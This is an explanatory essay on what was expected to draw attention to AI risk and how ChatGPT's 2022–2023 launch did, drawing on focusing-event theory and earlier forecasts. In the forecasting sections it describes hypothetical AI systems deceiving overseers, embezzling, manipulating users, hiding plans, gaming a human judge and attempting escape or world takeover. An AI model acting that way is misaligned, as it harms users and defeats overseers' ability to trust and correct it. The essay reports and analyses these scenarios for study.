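# What was expected to draw attention to AI risk, and what did in 2022–2023

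## How an event turns into attention, concern and action

AI risk is the range of harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause, up to human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects (existential risk). Before late 2022, many people who worked on the subject expected the world to notice it after an accident or another visible failure by an AI system. Mass attention came instead from ChatGPT, a free chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and within months from public warnings by leading researchers.

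"Noticing" is a loose word for the four separate steps those people expected. An event happens, people pay attention to it, some of them come to worry about a particular risk, and a government or company then acts on that risk. A forecast can be right about one step and wrong about the next.

Political scientists call the second step salience, meaning how much attention the public, the press or officials give an issue at a given time, whatever they think of it. A salience shock is a rise in salience that happens within days or months and that an observer can trace to one event or a close series of events. The event that started it is the trigger. Concern is narrower than salience, since millions of people can look up a new product because they want to use it, without being worried about it. The response is whatever institutions then do, such as passing a law, funding an office or delaying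 a product.

School shootings in the United States show how an event can fail to produce attention, concern or action. A shot fired in an empty classroom may never make the national news. The murders at Columbine High School in 1999 did, but *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) reports that people drew very different lessons from such shootings. Some blamed easy access to guns, while others blamed video games and music, lax parents or thin funding for school programmes. A viewer who came away alarmed about video games had paid full attention without becoming concerned about guns. In the laws Birkland studied, Congress did not act on the concern about guns either, and settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security.

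### What to call the event

Writers on AI risk have half a dozen names for an event that alerts people to the danger, and they do not use them consistently. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects the definitions on its reference page *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). Most of them come from other authors.

| Term | What makes an event count | Must it do harm? |
|---|---|---|
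| Warning shot | A global catastrophe indirectly lowers existential risk, because it raises concern about later catastrophes | Yes, on a large scale |
| Fire alarm | The event creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable | No |
| Warning sign | The event raises concern about some category of existential risk | No |
| Trigger event | A shocking, highly publicised incident vividly reveals a social problem to the public | Not by definition |
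| Sputnik moment | People agree that they must act, often on seeing that a rival country has a technology they lack | No |

Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it too, so nobody need fear looking foolish by acting first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, introduced the fire alarm analogy to the debate in 2017 to argue that advanced AI would not have such an alarm. The term "trigger event" comes from the theory of protest, and "Sputnik moment" comes from the American reaction to the Soviet satellite of 1957.

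Only a warning shot requires harm, but AI Impacts adds that people sometimes use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign". In that looser sense, a warning shot is any event short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger risk seriously. This ambiguity makes old predictions hard to score. If someone said in 2018 that governments would act after a warning shot, government action prompted by a chatbot could confirm the prediction in the loose sense, but the strict sense would require a global disaster.

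A worse problem for forecasters is that all five definitions include the event's effect. An event that raised no concern about AI would not count as a warning sign, so it is uninformative to predict that a warning sign would raise concern. A forecaster needs to know whether an event, described only by what an observer could see on the day, would change anybody's mind. Lists of past cases have the same problem. AI Impacts picked its historical cases because they had raised concern, which leaves out the accidents that everybody ignored. Its list may therefore help someone estimate how often concern leads to policy, but it cannot help them estimate how often an accident leads to concern.

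Birkland faced the same circularity in studying disasters. He writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects have had time to appear, and he calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning it explains events only in hindsight. But he thinks someone who knows both the event and the policy community around it can attempt a prediction.

One solution is to sort events by what happens in them. In an accident trigger, an AI system does harm or visibly departs from what its operators intended. In a demonstration trigger, an AI system shows what it can do without hurting anyone. In a testimony trigger, people with recognised expertise publicly state their concern. An observer can tell these apart on the day of the event, before any polling. An event counts as a trigger only if it draws enough attention, so until that is known, it is a candidate.

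Oliver Guest, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2023, left the cause open. His "risk awareness moment" is the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant audiences that extreme measures to reduce them become "possible, though not inevitable". The cause may be a weapon that kills civilians against its commander's intent, a persuasive film, a politician's speech or a steady run of impressive research results. Concern may rise in one jump, in several, or smoothly. A measure counts as extreme if it is far outside what politicians would currently discuss, or if it would be very burdensome, like monitoring what the largest computing clusters are running. Who has to be worried depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps voters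 too.

Guest cautions that such a moment does not guarantee an effective response. Institutions may move too slowly. People who understand the dangers may also see the benefits and decide that the risk is worth taking. Countries may fail to reach an agreement they would all prefer because they don't trust each other to keep it. People may also worry about the wrong danger, or at least a different one. Alarm about unreliable AI in nuclear weapons systems, for example, would not necessarily help anyone who wanted to regulate a general-purpose system with goals of its own. The concept is hard to apply, though, because if no extreme measure passes, an outsider has little way of telling whether governments failed to act on such a moment or it never came.

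### Three models of attention and policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that moves an issue up the public and official agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* developed the idea by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his criteria. The event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Advocates then present the event as proof that existing policy failed and propose a remedy, while their opponents try to delay action until concern fades. Birkland looks for effects in the two years after an event, though some fade much sooner and others last longer. He finds that an event can break a policy deadlock, speed up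 an existing trend or change nothing. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is reputed to have killed the American nuclear industry, but Birkland cites earlier research that found the industry already had almost no prospects by 1974.

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 to cover disasters, a policymaker's personal experience, and "a powerful symbol that catches on". One such symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to represent the rising cost of medicine. Birkland would exclude personal experiences and symbols because they don't happen at a definite time and place. A harmless chatbot has a release date, but is otherwise more like a symbol such as the scanner than a disaster such as an oil spill.

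Kingdon's larger claim was that a new policy needs three things, only one of which is attention to a problem. He described them as separate streams, a metaphor that Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016). In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often over years and sometimes for a different problem, and revise them until they look feasible and affordable. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood determine whether anyone in power wants to act. A policy window is the short period when the three coincide and a measure can pass. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves on faster than people can design a law, so somebody has to have the solution ready beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only when policymakers know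 that a solution exists. The USA Patriot Act is a good example of a solution prepared in advance. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Birkland observes that many of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years.

Kingdon's model gives forecasters limited guidance on how long a policy window stays open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the window as "often fleeting" and acknowledge complaints that scholars in the field share a vocabulary but not definitions. The model also doesn't easily explain the long periods when policy doesn't change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) pairs it with the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argue that stable "policy monopolies" control both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that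 handle it. Policy can change when a monopoly breaks down.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how the public gains and loses interest in a problem, in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, conditions are bad but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people learn what a fix would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored and a newer issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Downs did not say how long the stages last. He thought problems were more likely to go through the cycle if they hurt a minority, arise from something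 that benefits a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. The institutions people create while alarm is high outlast it, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover.

Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public learns the cost. Peters and Hogwood argued in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that the order matters because, if government acts first, an agency with staff and a budget already exists when interest fades, and it will not abolish itself. They tested the cycle on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each time an organisation was founded, replaced or closed. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the period of greatest public concern or immediately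 after it. In the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, where the data allow a comparison, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This is decent evidence that governments act while people are still worried and that something remains afterwards. But figures grouped by decade can't show whether the useful period after an event is three months or three years.

### How to measure each step

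Researchers usually measure public attention by searches and news counts. Google publishes the relative volume of searches for a term over time, which shows what people looked up without a survey. To test whether COVID-19 had behaved like a focusing event, DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories from 1995 to August 2020 that named it, or one of several earlier diseases, in the headline or opening paragraph. They measured officials' attention by counting entries in the Congressional Record, which records what members say on the floor of Congress. The pandemic had a profound effect on both counts, even though it fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, because it was not sudden, a surprise to experts, or confined to one place. An event can therefore cause a large rise in attention without closely fitting that definition. These measures cannot distinguish fear from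 enthusiasm, so a surge in searches for "ChatGPT" is poor evidence that anyone was worried about AI.

Polls measure concern, but their results depend heavily on the question. If a pollster asks whether AI could be dangerous, a person who has never thought about it may still say yes. Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem facing the United States is a stricter test because respondents must name the issue unprompted. Polls of the general public also show little about how worried officials and company executives are, which may matter more when only they can take the action in question.

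The response to an event shows up in laws, budgets and institutions, which take longer to appear than a spike in searches. Peters and Hogwood preferred to track organisations rather than budgets, because a budget can grow through inertia without any politician taking an interest, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit. They conceded that a reorganisation may change little beyond the organisation chart. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a law passed after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws give existing programmes more money without closely examining whether those programmes work.

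## What forecasters expected before ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most people who wrote about how the world would come to notice AI risk took existential risk seriously themselves. They disagreed about whether a frightening accident would come before a catastrophe, and those who expected such an accident disagreed about whether anybody would react sensibly. A few thought something else might draw attention, such as an impressive demonstration or a good book, but none of the forecasts below mentions a popular chatbot.

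Many forecasts made before ChatGPT concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, because forecasters expected the worst dangers to arrive with it.

### An accident that would persuade sceptics

In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote for AI Impacts, opened an online discussion by asking which AI "warning shots" were plausible. He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as officials and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. He specified that the event would have to change the minds of more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time.

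Kokotajlo's example was an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets as far as North Korea before somebody stops it. He thought this would presumably persuade people but was unlikely to happen. The system would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage but not capable enough to succeed, and he thought very few systems would fit that description. Such a system would also probably understand its own weakness and wait until it was stronger. The most likely exception he could think of was a system with little to gain from waiting, which might attempt an escape with only a 1 percent chance of success. He gave something like that about a 5 percent chance of happening.

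One respondent asked whether the same argument worked for humans, since plenty of people can kill or frighten others though hardly anybody can take over a country. The respondent expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers to desert, and expected the systems to cover up what they had done. Most systems would behave well most of the time, but occasional failures would make the news and convince most people that there was a serious problem. The respondent gave perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance to Kokotajlo's picture, in which every system wanted to take over the world, so the only frightening event anyone could see was a failed attempt.

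A less comforting possibility in the same reply was that developers might gradually fix the ordinary failures until the only ones left came from treacherous systems that waited for a good opportunity. The earlier failures would then serve as a warning only as far as people generalised from them. For example, a company that had fixed an embezzling assistant might believe it had solved embezzlement, and learn nothing about systems that behave well until they have a better chance of succeeding.

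Kokotajlo still thought that persuading half the sceptics would take at least an attempt to seize the world, because a sceptic could dismiss an AI assistant that embezzled money as an isolated case. But he agreed that smaller incidents might persuade 10 percent of them. He also accepted that his definition had unfairly counted only single events. A series of minor incidents that gradually won over most sceptics would be just as good, and he now thought it much more likely.

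The 50 percent threshold is so high that it nearly settles the argument. The respondent doubted that any existential risk would ever again produce an event that met it. Someone else suggested an asteroid that had to be deflected from hitting the Earth, then wondered whether even that would be enough. Kokotajlo's 5 percent is his estimate for one extreme kind of accident, so it is a poor guide to how likely he thought the world was to notice AI risk. When the threshold was lowered to 10 percent, his view and the respondent's were fairly close.

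COVID-19 was spreading as they wrote, and both used it as a comparison. The respondent predicted that it would not change the minds of half the people who were sceptical about existential risk from pandemics. Kokotajlo thought it was too early to say. He expected that if the disease killed millions, most people would see the incompetence behind the deaths and support more spending on preparation.

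Other participants tried to think of accidents in which a dangerous AI system would defeat itself. A system that did not understand that it ran on a physical machine might do great damage and then destroy its own data centre. Another, whose only goal was to damage its own computer within the next hour, might hack a nuclear missile and aim it at itself. Kokotajlo put the probability of such accidents below 1 percent, because he thought a system able to hack the missile could probably also make a copy of itself with longer-term goals.

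### How large an accident, and how likely

In a later exchange, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, one participant gave separate probabilities for accidents of different sizes, which made the exchange more useful for forecasting.

| Size of the accident | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some real damage, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
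| Comparable to something the law punishes | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| A great deal of damage and huge news | An AI system blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI system tries and fails to release a pandemic that would kill everyone | 20% |

These figures assume that AI abilities improve without a sudden jump, and that nobody has solved the underlying problem by the time AI systems can do damage on the scale in question. The forecaster warned that the examples seemed somewhat implausible, and chose 20 percent for the failed takeover mainly out of reluctance to give an extreme number. The incidents below the first row had already happened, and nobody had found them alarming. In one, a robot hand had learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to the human judge to be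 grasping it.

Another researcher in the exchange expected no warning about deception. He worried about a model that behaves well in training while holding a different aim, which it means to pursue later. If the developer missed this and released the model, many copies would be running at once, and they could coordinate to turn on people irreversibly. He counted only obvious real-world harm as a warning shot, so a deceptive model caught in a laboratory would not qualify, though the forecaster with the table would have counted it.

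A third participant compared such systems to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The captain may see no failed mutinies beforehand, because the sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them to win. The forecaster accepted that AI systems might make no failed attempt at world takeover before a successful one, but didn't think this mattered much, because everyone knows that people constantly deceive each other over smaller things, and AI systems would presumably do so too.

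By this point they mostly agreed that small accidents were coming, but they disagreed about how much caution these would produce. The participant with the mutiny example thought small accidents would make institutions and AI projects moderately more careful, and that only a failed takeover would make them much more careful. The forecaster expected even the small accidents to cause a major increase in caution, at least if people were not already being very careful. Neither offered a historical case showing how much caution an accident of a given size had produced.

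### Researchers who would learn from failure

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, had already argued in August 2019 that small failures could help. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) reports his "extremely rough" guess of a 90 percent chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those most concerned about the distant future.

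Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually. Systems would fail in less serious ways before they could fail in ways that caused extinction. Researchers would learn from those failures and fix the cause, rather than patch the symptom and release the system again. Shah knew that several of his colleagues would reject this last step. His evidence for it was the large amount of research on fairness that followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

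Shah reasoned the same way about deception. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a system doing it earlier, in a less serious case. An interviewer asked whether researchers might see deception and fail to recognise it. Shah thought an investigation would normally follow, but admitted he had no particular argument for why a system couldn't hide its intent.

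Shah's forecast depends much less on the outside world than Kokotajlo's does. It requires only that the researchers working on the system notice the failure and repair it, so it could come true without news coverage or new laws. The fairness example only partly supports this forecast, because researchers could study unfairness while the products stayed on sale. It is weak evidence about what a company would do if the only safe response were to withdraw a profitable system.

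### Policy papers that expected accidents

Policy researchers also expected accidents. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, called them inevitable, drawing on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow argued that some technologies are too complex for their operators to fully understand while they are running, and so tightly coupled that a fault in one part immediately affects the next. He called serious accidents in such systems normal because nobody can design them out. Maas thought many uses of AI had both features, and that AI's speed made errors harder to stop. Extra safety devices might not help much, since each one adds a part that can fail, and operators who trust them may take more risks.

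Maas wrote that, despite all these accidents, "We may not get many warning shots". Operators of a nuclear plant or an airliner can learn from close calls, but with some AI systems nobody knows what a close call would look like. His view also implies that an accident could attract attention and still mislead people about the risk. He worried that if people thought of factory robots, self-driving cars and malfunctioning chatbots, they would underestimate how far and how fast an error could spread through networked systems that nobody could see into.

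Three years later, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, used invented cases to try to make the danger vivid (Arnold and Toner, 2021, *AI Accidents*). In one, a fleet of driverless taxis brakes for any human face near the windscreen, and causes thousands of collisions when city buses start carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face on them. In another, a missile defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for an attack and fires interceptors, which Chinese commanders take for the start of a war. Arnold and Toner expected many events like these "in the coming years", though they did not claim that these particular ones would happen.

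They also listed accidents that had already happened. Self-driving cars had crashed, police had arrested people whom facial recognition had misidentified, and an algorithm that many hospitals used to find high-risk patients had turned out to be racially biased.

Neither paper predicted that regulation would follow an accident. Maas recommended precaution, including limits on how fast or how independently a system could act outside its intended setting. Arnold and Toner wanted the United States government to fund safety research and testing, cooperate with other countries, and collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it already did in aviation. They warned that policymakers would be too late if they waited until AI was everywhere to try to understand the risk.

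### The argument that no alarm would ring

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no event that would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start working on safety. He was answering people who said that AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He replied that if they planned to start later, they must be waiting for such an event.

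His argument begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three failed to react, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted 10 percent of the time. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while discreetly watching the others, sees that they look calm too, and concludes that there is no emergency.

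Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, because so many alarms are false. But people leave the building when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back more from fear of embarrassment than from doubt about the fire. The question for AI was whether progress could ever produce a sign so clear that everyone would feel free to act on it.

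He thought it could not, partly because even inventors have misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. He expected people outside the leading project to be even more surprised, because they know less than the people inside it. In *AI Governance*, a University of Oxford research agenda, Dafoe (2018) repeated Yudkowsky's Wright example and added penicillin, which took about ten years to go from Alexander Fleming's discovery to a convincing demonstration and a major funder.

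An AI researcher's own sense of difficulty is no better a signal. Companies pay their engineers to do what is barely possible, so the work always feels hard. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had struggled to do about five years earlier, but people at the frontier would always be struggling with something.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant had any real model of progress. At one conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. He found further support in a survey of 352 researchers. The group's forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better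 and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the figure was 121 years. A reader of the essay had a less damning explanation for the gap. The researchers who got the occupations question had first had to date the automation of several particular jobs, and may have pushed the final answer back to stay consistent. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of pure guesswork than it looks, though the researchers still can't have thought very hard about the question.

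Last, Yudkowsky expected that people could discount any achievement that seemed to be a sign by arguing that the task was easier than it had seemed. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go in 2016, was more significant because its methods were more general, but people could still argue that Go had simply turned out to be easy.

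Leading researchers had said in print that, to be convinced AGI was close, they would have to see how to build it with their current tools, find that their work no longer felt difficult, or meet a system that seemed clever in conversation in ways they could not explain. Yudkowsky replied that a system that met the last condition would already be an AGI. He thought a flood of striking results might make it respectable to say that AGI was fifteen or even ten years away, but he expected other experts to go on disagreeing almost until AGI arrived.

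Much of this is persuasive about experts, who can always find another reading of a new result. But Yudkowsky was arguing that there would never be common knowledge that AGI was imminent, and common knowledge is a very strong condition. Even without it, millions of people could become interested in AI and governments could pass laws about it while experts went on arguing about dates. One reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If researchers agreed beforehand on what they would do when AI reached some milestone, an otherwise ambiguous signal might lead them to act.

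### Warnings that would not help

Other pessimists accepted that there might be a clear warning but doubted that it would do much good. In October 2022 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, cited COVID-19 as evidence. The pandemic had killed millions, yet governments had done little to prevent a worse one, and Soares saw no good reason to expect them to do better after an AI accident.

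The pandemic is a fair test of the link between attention and action because governments clearly noticed it. Kokotajlo had suggested in 2020 that millions of deaths would persuade most people to pay for preparation, and the disappointing result counted against that forecast. But the pandemic is only one case. The Exxon Valdez oil spill did far less harm and led to a major law the following year, which suggests that the size of a disaster does not reliably predict the response.

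A colleague of Soares at MIRI put numbers on a similar view in 2022. He counted an event as a warning shot if people widely blamed it on AI, it was about as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it was at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, which would mean roughly 300 deaths. He gave such an event a 12 percent chance of ever happening, and a 6 percent chance of happening more than six years before AGI either destroyed or saved the world. If a warning shot happened in 2023 and AGI was due in 2050, he estimated an 85 percent chance that it would make no major difference, a 12 percent chance that it would make the situation a lot worse, and a 3 percent chance that it would make it a lot better. He described all of these figures as unstable and would not have wanted anyone to base a plan on them.

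He had several reasons for thinking a warning might do harm. The countries that were already the most careful would probably pass the strictest rules, which would slow the wrong researchers. An event can frighten people without giving them the understanding they need to respond well. Frightened people make bad decisions about complicated problems, and a bad law is hard to remove. Researchers might resent the new rules and turn against AI safety as a whole. An accident could also convince governments and investors that AI was extremely powerful and that they should build more of it.

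People had long worried that awareness could speed up a race. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, thought the world's political and business elites probably would not handle the arrival of AI well. His *Elites and AI* (2013) collected other people's opinions on whether they would. The economist James Miller feared that the United States and China might each rush to build superhuman AI, even if both understood that haste could destroy the world, because each would fear the other getting there first. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, imagined steady progress with no obvious trouble, followed by a "last-minute scramble" to slow things down that would probably come too late.

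### Demonstrations, books and slow realisation

Some forecasters expected attention to AI risk to grow even without an accident or other single dramatic event. The optimists in *Elites and AI* included Paul Christiano, a researcher who thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with humans was coming, and that governments and scientists would grow more concerned about safety as it did. He also expected developers to get practice, because each hard problem of control would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected the dangers of AI to become steadily more salient as information spread. A reader who commented on the collection said his own proposal, a quiet government department staffed by technical experts, would work better without an "AI Sputnik moment".

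In June 2020, three months after he started the discussion of warning shots, Kokotajlo published *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, a list of things that might happen before AGI and change how people dealt with it. In one entry, he suggested that interest among the public and governments might rise because of "an impressive demonstration or a bad accident" (Kokotajlo, 2020), or fall if other issues crowded AI out or the danger came to seem smaller or more distant.

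Kokotajlo was just as open-minded about what people would do next. He thought they might panic or start a movement for the rights of AI systems. Major countries might begin enormous projects to build AGI, or people might rush away from it if they came to see it as immoral or dangerous, like human cloning. If attention rose and AGI didn't soon follow, he thought a period of disillusionment might set in, which is close to the fourth stage of Downs's cycle.

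Kokotajlo's entry about an impressive demonstration came closer than any other forecast made before ChatGPT to naming the kind of trigger that mattered, but it was hardly a prediction. He described the list as a "fun speculative brainstorm", and its entries varied greatly in plausibility. Readers could give each possibility a probability and press a button to generate a random future. He also listed software that understands human language well, and suggested that it might help with safety research, settle disputes or finish a programmer's code, but he did not mention that it might also be the impressive demonstration.

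One participant in the March 2020 discussion suggested a really well-written book on AI safety, or some other public outreach campaign. Kokotajlo answered that a few great books had already helped, but he doubted that any book would ever convert more than half of the sceptics. The participant thought that a lot of books and articles over several years might. The MIRI forecaster who expected so little from accidents thought that an excellent podcast, if it became popular with AI researchers, could change what they talked about at work, and that many hours of discussion would teach them much more than a disaster could. These suggestions come closest to what happened in the spring of 2023, when experts' statements drew attention, although none involved famous researchers issuing a public warning.

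Dafoe's research agenda describes a trigger that the public might never see. In the scenario, a leading AI laboratory comes to believe that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory knows roughly what is coming, but not which ability will arrive first or how to make it safe. Dafoe asked what researchers should have ready to tell laboratories, governments and the public at such a moment. This is close to Kingdon's point that a solution has to exist before the policy window opens, though here the window opens inside a company. In a later essay, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) predicted that the field would become one of the most important global issue areas, but did not name a trigger or give a date more exact than "the coming decades".

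### Whose expectations these were

All of this comes from a small group of people, many of whom knew each other's work and argued in the same places. The 50 percent threshold, the 5 percent estimate and the line about demonstrations all came from Kokotajlo. Muehlhauser warned that his collection did not represent any particular group, and a reader agreed that the sample was "very locally biased".

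Even people inside the group were unsure what their colleagues believed. In the exchange about accidents of different sizes, one participant said that hardly anybody expected a failed attempt at world takeover, and another said he had met several people who did. The MIRI forecaster claimed in 2022 that many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, were confident of a warning shot and had built their plans around one. He was criticising them, so he may have exaggerated, and no survey had asked them. After Yudkowsky's essay appeared, somebody involved in surveys of AI researchers suggested asking them what their personal fire alarm would be. Dated answers from a few hundred researchers would be better evidence than the surviving remarks.

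The forecasts are also hard to score. Few of them have both a date and a probability, and the ones that do usually depend on conditions that may never hold, such as smooth progress with no solution to the safety problem. Most were about the last warning before a catastrophe, because the forecasters wanted to know whether humanity would get a chance to save itself. Hardly anyone forecast whether newspapers, voters and ministers would take an interest years earlier, while AI systems were still fairly weak. The fame of a chatbot in 2023 does not show that it was wrong to give a failed takeover a 5 percent chance. It could be evidence against only the broader forecasts, which said or assumed that governments and the public would pay little attention until something went badly wrong.

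## ChatGPT and the first months of mass attention, November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website that answered typed questions and instructions in fluent prose. The release was a demonstration rather than an accident, since it hurt nobody and the product did roughly what OpenAI intended. Over the next four months, news coverage of AI multiplied, Microsoft added a related chatbot to its Bing search engine, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Most of the attention went to what these products could do and how people might misuse them, and a small share went to extreme risks.

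### A release that OpenAI thought was minor

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a word and adding it to the text. A model trained only to predict the next word will continue a text but may not answer a question, so OpenAI trained it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

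Little of the underlying ability was new. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT was built from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. GPT-3 had come out in 2020. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) describes the chatbot as an overnight sensation built on decades of research. For most people, the new thing was a free web page where they could talk to such a model.

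OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced ChatGPT as an early demo with a lot of limitations. The company warned that it would sometimes follow harmful instructions, show bias, or guess what a user meant when it should ask. On ChatGPT's third anniversary, the programmer Willison (2025) collected what staff had since said about the launch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that nobody there had been "that enamored by it". The company had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on versions for particular fields, and returned to it in November after those failed to catch on internally. According to the trade publication IT World Canada, Brockman also recalled that test users had not known what to ask it.

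According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI launched ChatGPT so quietly that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the mainstream. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal thought that people who spent so much time working on the models forgot how surprising the models could be to everyone else.

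The accounts of the shelved project and the bets are specific and agree with the modest tone of Altman's announcement, though they date from after ChatGPT's success and may exaggerate the surprise because it makes a good story. The staff knew the product and its release date, yet their most optimistic bet was too low by at least a factor of ten. This makes the outside forecasters' failure to predict ChatGPT's success more excusable. It also suggests that developers' sense of what is impressive is a poor guide to what the public will find impressive.

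### How many people used it

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a figure from OpenAI. They based it partly on web traffic data from the firm Similarweb. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), the site averaged about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. UBS called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

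The 100 million figure is a rough estimate. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives 123 million from the same UBS note, and calls them visitors in one place and active users in another. One person with a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors. In the week of the note, Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* reported a higher daily number, but it counted visits, and one visitor can make several. UBS put the time to reach 100 million monthly users at nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Even if its estimate for ChatGPT was twice the true number, about 50 million people were using it two months after its release.

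### Why people tried it and told others

ChatGPT was free to try and required no technical skill. People could ask about whatever they already knew, and most had written essays, letters or emails, so they could judge the answers. They could also share the results, and Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the release. These were short enough to read while scrolling, and anyone without an idea of what to ask could copy someone else's. That may be how the public got past the difficulty that had stumped OpenAI's test users.

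Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the launch as a focusing event, using the term more loosely than Birkland to include product launches that a company stages to get attention. They offer three reasons why ChatGPT caused much more discussion than DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. More jobs involve producing text than pictures, people find it harder to tell a machine's text from a person's, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft made the technology look serious and brought more coverage.

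The first two reasons are plausible. The third can explain the second wave of interest but hardly the first million users, because the news of Microsoft's plans came in January. Rauchfleisch and colleagues also describe the launch as carefully staged, which is hard to reconcile with a release that many of the company's own employees missed. OpenAI let anybody use the product, and the users then generated most of the publicity. Nobody has tested the features separately, for instance by releasing the same chatbot only to paying customers, so it is impossible to say how much of the reaction each one caused.

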